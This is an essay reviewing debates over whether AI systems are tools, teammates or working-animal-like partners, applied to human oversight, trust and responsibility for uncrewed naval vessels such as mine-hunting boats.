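Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, considers every computing machine a tool. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on working with AI, he wants people to stop portraying machines as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to describe them as powerful appliances and remotely operated devices.

A tool in this sense can do a lot by itself. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists four models that Shneiderman offers designers. Supertools amplify what a person can do, through rich displays and actions that are easy to reverse. People operate tele-bots from a distance, with continuous feedback. Active appliances handle standardized tasks, and control centers let people oversee automated systems and step in. Seahawk is a tele-bot when a sailor steers it. When it navigates between waypoints by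 itself, the console on the controlling ship is a small control center.

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman puts responsibility first among the differences between people and computers. No legal system holds a computer liable, and Shneiderman expects that to continue. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge and the lunar module was not a partner. Shneiderman also notes that the US Air Force began calling its drones "remotely piloted" to make clear who was responsible for them. The Navy's word "unmanned" is less helpful for identifying who is responsible, since it means only that nobody is aboard.

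Shneiderman's other main worry is that designers who set out to build a teammate will copy people. One group designed a rescue robot that sent its operators written descriptions of its camera images, although the images would have given them more information sooner. A mine-hunting boat designed the same way might announce "possible mine ahead" aloud without showing the sonar image.

Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher, had shown in many experiments that people respond socially to computers that behave like people. But in a 2007 paper, Victoria Groom and Nass concluded that "robots fail as teammates", a line Shneiderman quotes. They judged robots by the standards for a good member in research on human teams, such as sharing a mental model of the task and putting the team's needs first. In their view, robots lacked the humanlike mental models and sense of self needed to meet these standards.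 People who hear a robot called a teammate expect it to meet them and turn against it when it falls short. Groom and Nass preferred arrangements in which people and robots compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Their judgment of what robots can do is partly out of date, since a current language model can follow a changing plan far better than any robot of 2007 could. Their warning about disappointment holds up better because it is about the gap between what people expect and what they get, and a fluent machine can quickly lead people to expect more than it delivers.

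*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Robbins, Evans and Bryson, 2023) focuses on ownership. It argues that collaborators are of similar status, in that both can act intentionally or bear moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom to choose the means, but at least one person always chooses the ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of whoever works beside the machine. Most people's AI "co-workers" will belong to their employer, which makes the machines an extension of capital rather than labor. Bryson's later *Limits of Autonomy* (2026) contends that companies are exploiting people's tendency to anthropomorphize.

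Part of this argument is weaker at sea. An admiral sets goals for sailors as well as for boats, so pursuing somebody else's goals does not disqualify a crew member. Sailors differ from boats mainly because they can refuse an unlawful order and be punished for a wrong choice. The point about interests still applies to contractors. A company that sells a vessel has some reason to make its software sound confident, and an officer who thinks of the software as a shipmate may be slower to suspect this.

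However, calling something a collaboration need not hide who is responsible. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They are collaborating, and the adult is to blame. The comparison fits a supervised boat well, but less well once the radio link is down, because the supervisor, like an adult who has gone home, can no longer give orders. Giving a child a gun and leaving would still be blameworthy in itself, though.

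Nyholm's example shows that people can assign blame correctly, but not that they will. Researchers could test whether they do by giving mock boards of inquiry the same collision to investigate, with logs that refer to "the system" for half the boards and "our AI teammate" for the rest.

Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information, raised a milder objection in correspondence with Shneiderman, partly reprinted in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (Shneiderman, 2026). Shah agreed that AI is a tool but thought "just a tool" understated the practical stakes, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or blur who is accountable. Shah blamed this difference on people deploying AI systems as if they had agency, and preferred Shneiderman's word "supertool". Shah's worry is that "tool" may sound too reassuring. That could matter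 on a warship, where a watchstander who would question a colleague might accept whatever the instruments show.

### Teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) is still the most detailed account of what a machine would have to do to be a teammate. It starts with what people need to work together. They must agree, usually without saying so, to pursue the shared work and to repair misunderstandings when they find them. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. People must also be able to predict each other's actions, be willing to adjust their own at each other's request, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

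The Compact requires anyone who is about to drop out to signal this to the others. The synthetic pilot in the Arizona experiments stopped responding without doing so. Repairing mistaken beliefs is just as important. The Gettysburg shootdown might not have happened if someone had corrected the crew's belief that all friendly aircraft had landed.

Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers. The naval examples in the table are invented.

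| Challenge | What an uncrewed vessel might do |
|---|---|
| Keep the Basic Compact | Report that it can no longer do its part |
| Model the other members | Recognize that its operator is having trouble |
| Be predictable | Turn when and where its operator expects |
| Be directable | Accept new limits in the middle of a mission |
| Show its status and intentions | Announce a turn before making it |
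| Interpret signals | Treat a burst of hurried orders as a sign of trouble |
| Negotiate goals | Propose a smaller search area when time is short |
| Plan collaboratively | Offer a draft route that people can change |
| Help manage attention | Interrupt for a mine but not for a floating crate |
| Keep the cost of coordination down | Use terms its operators already know |

Some of this is ordinary engineering. Seahawk already steers around areas that its operators mark as off limits, and Klein and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, which people can change without rewriting the software. Helping to manage attention is harder. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. The pilots learn of the trouble only when the automation is near its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. An uncrewed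 vessel that corrects its rudder more and more in a rising sea could surprise its operator in the same way. A fixed alarm is a poor solution because it will usually sound too early or too late.

The requirements can also conflict. A vessel that adapts to its operator's habits may be easier to direct but harder to predict, and the operator may then become less willing to adapt to the vessel.

Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the Compact as people do. They thought some future machines might be team members "in the way a young child or a novice can be", taking language literally and missing nuance. Language models have since overcome much of that literal-mindedness. It is less clear whether any machine accepts a team's goals, as the Compact requires, or only acts in line with them.

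Shneiderman cites the same paper to support the equipment view, because Klein and colleagues also offered their challenges as cautionary tales about technology that disrupts coordination. Both sides can use the paper because it describes what a teammate must do but leaves open whether a machine will ever be able to do it.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, sets a less demanding standard. An AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the others. The committee added that "teammate" does not imply humanness, since people and animals make good teams. The word does not imply equal authority either, because the committee expected that people would have to manage AI carefully for the foreseeable future.

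Much of the quarrel with Shneiderman is over the meaning of "responsibilities". A machine can have responsibilities in the sense of assigned duties, as a lookout is responsible for the port side, but it cannot answer for the result. Shneiderman denies only that a computer can be answerable, and the committee's definition seems to require only duties. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of these debates, reports a similar complaint from Shneiderman's critics, who think the tool view confuses "teammates of humans", which work with people on interdependent problems, with "human teammates".

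Other researchers ask whether operators see a machine as a teammate, regardless of what it really is. *An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) divides this perception into six parts. The operator thinks that the machine can act for itself, means well, communicates richly, shares the operator's understanding of the task and is interested in a relationship beyond the task, and that the two depend on each other's work. Researchers drafted a questionnaire from the model and asked 232 Americans about the most advanced technology they used. Average ratings were around the middle of the scale.

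This fits Groom and Nass's conclusion better than it seems to, because a robot can fail as a teammate even when its operator sees it as one. Groom and Nass would expect the operator to be disappointed in that case. The six parts also differ in how useful they are to a navy. Interdependence, communication and a shared understanding of the task resemble the requirements of Klein and colleagues. But a mine-hunting boat doesn't need to seem well-meaning or take a personal interest in its operator. An operator who rated it highly on those points would be showing signs of attachment or overtrust.

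### Working animal

Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology thinks the words "user" and "tool" both mislead soldiers about machines that can surprise them. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) defines AI as a system that adapts to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system will always be somewhat unpredictable. The ability to adapt in this way is valuable in war, so armed forces will want more of it, and the systems that have it will probably be opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they turn inputs into outputs.

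One response is to have the machine explain itself. Wood doubts that this is enough, because people have to trust the explanation too, and a wrong explanation may damage trust more than none at all. Trust also doesn't require transparency, since people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds. Wood argues that, by Malle and Ullman's measure, an opaque weapon that did well in a wide range of tests could earn trust as capable and reliable, and even as ethical if it held back whenever civilians might be hurt.

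Working with a dog is a familiar relationship with an opaque partner, and it fits autonomous weapons better than two other comparisons writers have made. Dogs have bodies that suit them to some tasks, training that shapes how they perform them, and a capacity to disobey. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch, but the retriever bolts over every obstacle while the guide dog looks after the person it is leading. Some writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but Wood finds children too unpredictable and the moral problems of using them a distraction. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half horse, but that image suggests one fused creature and so hides the possibility that the machine will do something the human never intended.

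People come to trust dogs through familiarity. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders similarly sense that something is off before they can say what. Wood wants the same for AI and therefore gives the handler a part in every stage of a system's life:

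1. During training, the handler sees the data and the mistakes, and tries to trick or break the system.
2. In the field, an officer orders the handler to carry out a task with the system, and the handler decides whether using it would be lawful and safe. If not, the handler must halt the strike.
3. Afterward, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

The handler is also responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is responsible if the dog bites someone. The handler's job includes deciding when to lift restrictions on the system.

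The pet owner example is the weak point here because it shows that familiarity increases trust, but not that it makes trust more accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always good at predicting their pets and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. Familiarity and transparency may also work together, since students in one of the Australian experiments benefited from a fuller display only after practice.

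Time at sea may also teach a handler little about failures. If a vessel mishandles one encounter in 200, a handler who watches 400 encounters will see about two mistakes, too few to reveal a pattern. Someone who spent a week trying to fool the same software in a simulator might see dozens. This supports Wood's advice to bring handlers into training, rather than relying on the gut feelings of someone who has merely been around the machine for a long time. The US Navy would find this hard to arrange at present, since contractors develop much of the software before a lieutenant sees the vessel.

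Wood accepts that the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. AI systems may share a network, so one system's error can spread to many platforms, whereas a dog's bad habit stays with the dog. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because an animal may misbehave out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system fails because of programming errors, jamming or bad training data. A dog's mistake is usually specific to one situation, but a machine's may reveal a fault that needs urgent correction everywhere. Wood also does not see how an AI could be sincere with its handler, as a dog can.

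Holding handlers responsible for a system's mistakes is harder to justify when many systems share a fault. Suppose ten boats, each with its own handler, receive the same defective software and make the same mistake on the same day. Blaming the handlers would make little sense if none of them could have known about the defect. The rule is fairest when the handler knew enough to expect the mistake and had the power to stop it. Wood's handlers would have more of both than most operators do now, but a handler who lacked them would be blamed only for being the nearest person.

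*The New Breed* (2022), by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, compares robots with animals at length. A reviewer quoted in the book takes from it a reminder that people design robots but not animals, and could use robots to exploit our better nature. This is close to Bryson's complaint, and Wood's list of differences includes nothing similar.

### Seeing a machine as a collaborator

Wood ends with the stronger claim that handlers should view AI systems as collaborators, while understanding that the systems are not agents, at least not yet. The benefit comes from how the handler sees the machine, whatever the machine is. A handler who thinks of an unpredictable weapon as a kind of hammer will be careless with it, while one who thinks of it as a partner, like a dog, will expect it to act independently but remember that the handler is in charge.

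A handler can harmlessly plan around what a vessel "wants" to do without believing that it has wishes. But Wood wants people to "authentically view" these systems as collaborators, which seems to require more than a figure of speech. A handler would have to sincerely regard the machine as an agent while knowing that it is not one.

The benefits Wood describes do not depend on treating the system as a colleague. Sailors handle boilers and live ammunition with great care without thinking of them as colleagues. The warning "It may do something you don't expect" is enough to make an operator watchful. Shneiderman's supertools and control centers are very different from hammers, so rejecting the hammer comparison does not rule out the equipment view. Experience with software partners also supports that view, since calling a partner a teammate improved people's feelings toward it but not their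 results.

Wood's claim is also hard to reconcile with the warning about attachment, in which Wood fears that fondness for machines could defeat the purpose of sending them. Yet Wood hopes that handlers who stay with their "AI comrades" through repairs will develop an "enduring camaraderie". Bomb-disposal teams named and mourned their robots under much the same conditions, after months with one machine, joint work on its faults and dependence on it in danger. Wood would have handlers bond with the program rather than the boat, and admits that balancing teamwork against detachment will have no final solution.

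People can probably, to some extent, know a machine well without growing fond of it. A mechanic may know every weakness of an engine and be glad to see it scrapped. To test whether Wood's handlers need the camaraderie, researchers could have two groups spend equal time learning how a simulated boat fails, with one group naming the boat and treating it as a collaborator and the other keeping a list of its faults. If the first group were no better at spotting bad decisions but more reluctant to risk the boat, a navy could keep the training without encouraging camaraderie.

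### Familiarity after an update

A dog may change as it ages, but software can change suddenly when its developer releases a new version. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that plan and act over long periods, and warns that the "same" agent may follow a different decision policy from one occasion to the next. A model update, new instructions, access to new tools or a change in what the agent remembers can alter what it does well and how it fails, sometimes without the user knowing. A vessel's navigation software is easier to control if the navy decides when to update it, but the handler still has to relearn the vessel after each update.

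Suppose a handler has learned that a vessel misjudges small wooden boats in rain. An update fixes this but makes the vessel misjudge tugs towing barges. The handler still feels uneasy near wooden boats and relaxed near tugs. The handler's familiarity with the vessel is now worse than none, because a newcomer would not have a false sense of security about tugs.

Relearning takes time. If the new version mishandled 1 percent of encounters, the chance of seeing no errors in n encounters would be 0.99^n, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. A handler who wanted 95 percent confidence that the error rate was under 1 percent would therefore have to watch that many encounters in a row without an error. At ten encounters a day, this would take about a month at sea, and another update might arrive by then.

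Wood's scheme is part of the answer, because handlers who take part in retraining will know what changed and why. The navy could also give them a simulator loaded with the situations in which the old and new versions behave differently, and put off updates during a deployment unless they correct something dangerous. Delaying updates would leave known faults in place for longer. Software has an advantage over dogs, because what a handler learns about one boat applies to every boat running the same version. A handler who discovers a problem can therefore warn the whole fleet the same day.

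### Three descriptions of one order

In a hypothetical case, tankers have to pass through a strait that an enemy may have mined. An admiral orders an uncrewed boat with a mine-hunting sonar to search a channel, knowing that it may be blown up. If it finds nothing, a frigate will lead the tankers through. Halfway along, the boat swerves, returns to its route and reports nothing.

An operator who follows Shneiderman would open the sonar record and the boat's log and, if these did not show why it had swerved, steer the boat back by hand. One who follows Klein and colleagues would say the boat should have announced the turn, ask it for the reason, and make sure the frigate's chart did not show the missed patch as searched. A handler might recognize the swerve from training, when bubbles in another ship's wake interfered with the sonar. All three would search the patch again before letting the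 frigate in.

They would also all send the boat ahead of sailors. The teammate account includes no right to safety for machines, and Wood wants the boat to be attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose. The US Navy trains dolphins to find mines, but their handlers want them back. The animal comparison fails here because a dolphin can suffer, and nobody has shown that a boat can.

Some of the remaining disagreement is only about words. The HFES's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group*, a forum of human factors specialists, notes that people who defend the term "teammate" often point to search and rescue dogs. Shneiderman does not object to users calling their computers teammates, but mainly wants designers to stop building machines on that model. A sailor can therefore call a mine-hunting boat "shipmate" without contradicting either side.

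The advice differs more in the preparations, and when the handler and the instruments disagree. The table applies each account to four complications.

| | Equipment | Teammate | Working animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the navy spends its effort | Displays and controls | Messages between the boat and its operators | The handler's time with the software |
| The usual operator is ill | Any qualified operator takes over | Someone who has practiced with the boat takes over | The boat waits for another handler who knows that version, if the admiral can spare the time |
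| New software arrived last night | Repeat the acceptance tests | Tell everyone what has changed and rehearse | Let the handler try to break it first |
| The handler feels uneasy, but every reading is normal | Check the instruments, then go | Ask the boat about its status, then decide | The handler may hold the boat back |

The equipment column suits a cheap boat on a one-way mission very well. Months of a handler's time would be a lot to spend on a boat designed to explode, unless the knowledge carries over to identical boats. The mine-hunting boat is different because other people will act on its report, and if it wrongly reports a clear channel, the frigate's crew may die. That makes it worth having someone who knows how the sonar software fails, even if the boat itself is expendable.

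Whether the handler should have a veto when uneasy depends on how often that unease is right. The navy could ask handlers to write down any misgivings before each search, then compare them with what the search missed. Without such a record, an admiral with tankers waiting cannot tell whether a handler's misgivings are well founded or just nerves.

Suppose the admiral overrules the handler, the frigate hits a mine, and investigators find that the previous night's software had begun to discard the echoes of one type of mine. Shneiderman would look for the people who released the software and those who decided to rely on it. Wood would begin with the handler, but the handler did the job by objecting, so the inquiry would move on to the admiral and the software's release. Both would identify much the same people. The handler's position before the accident would differ, because only Wood makes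 refusing to use the boat part of the job. A junior sailor would need written authority to hold up a convoy because of a bad feeling.
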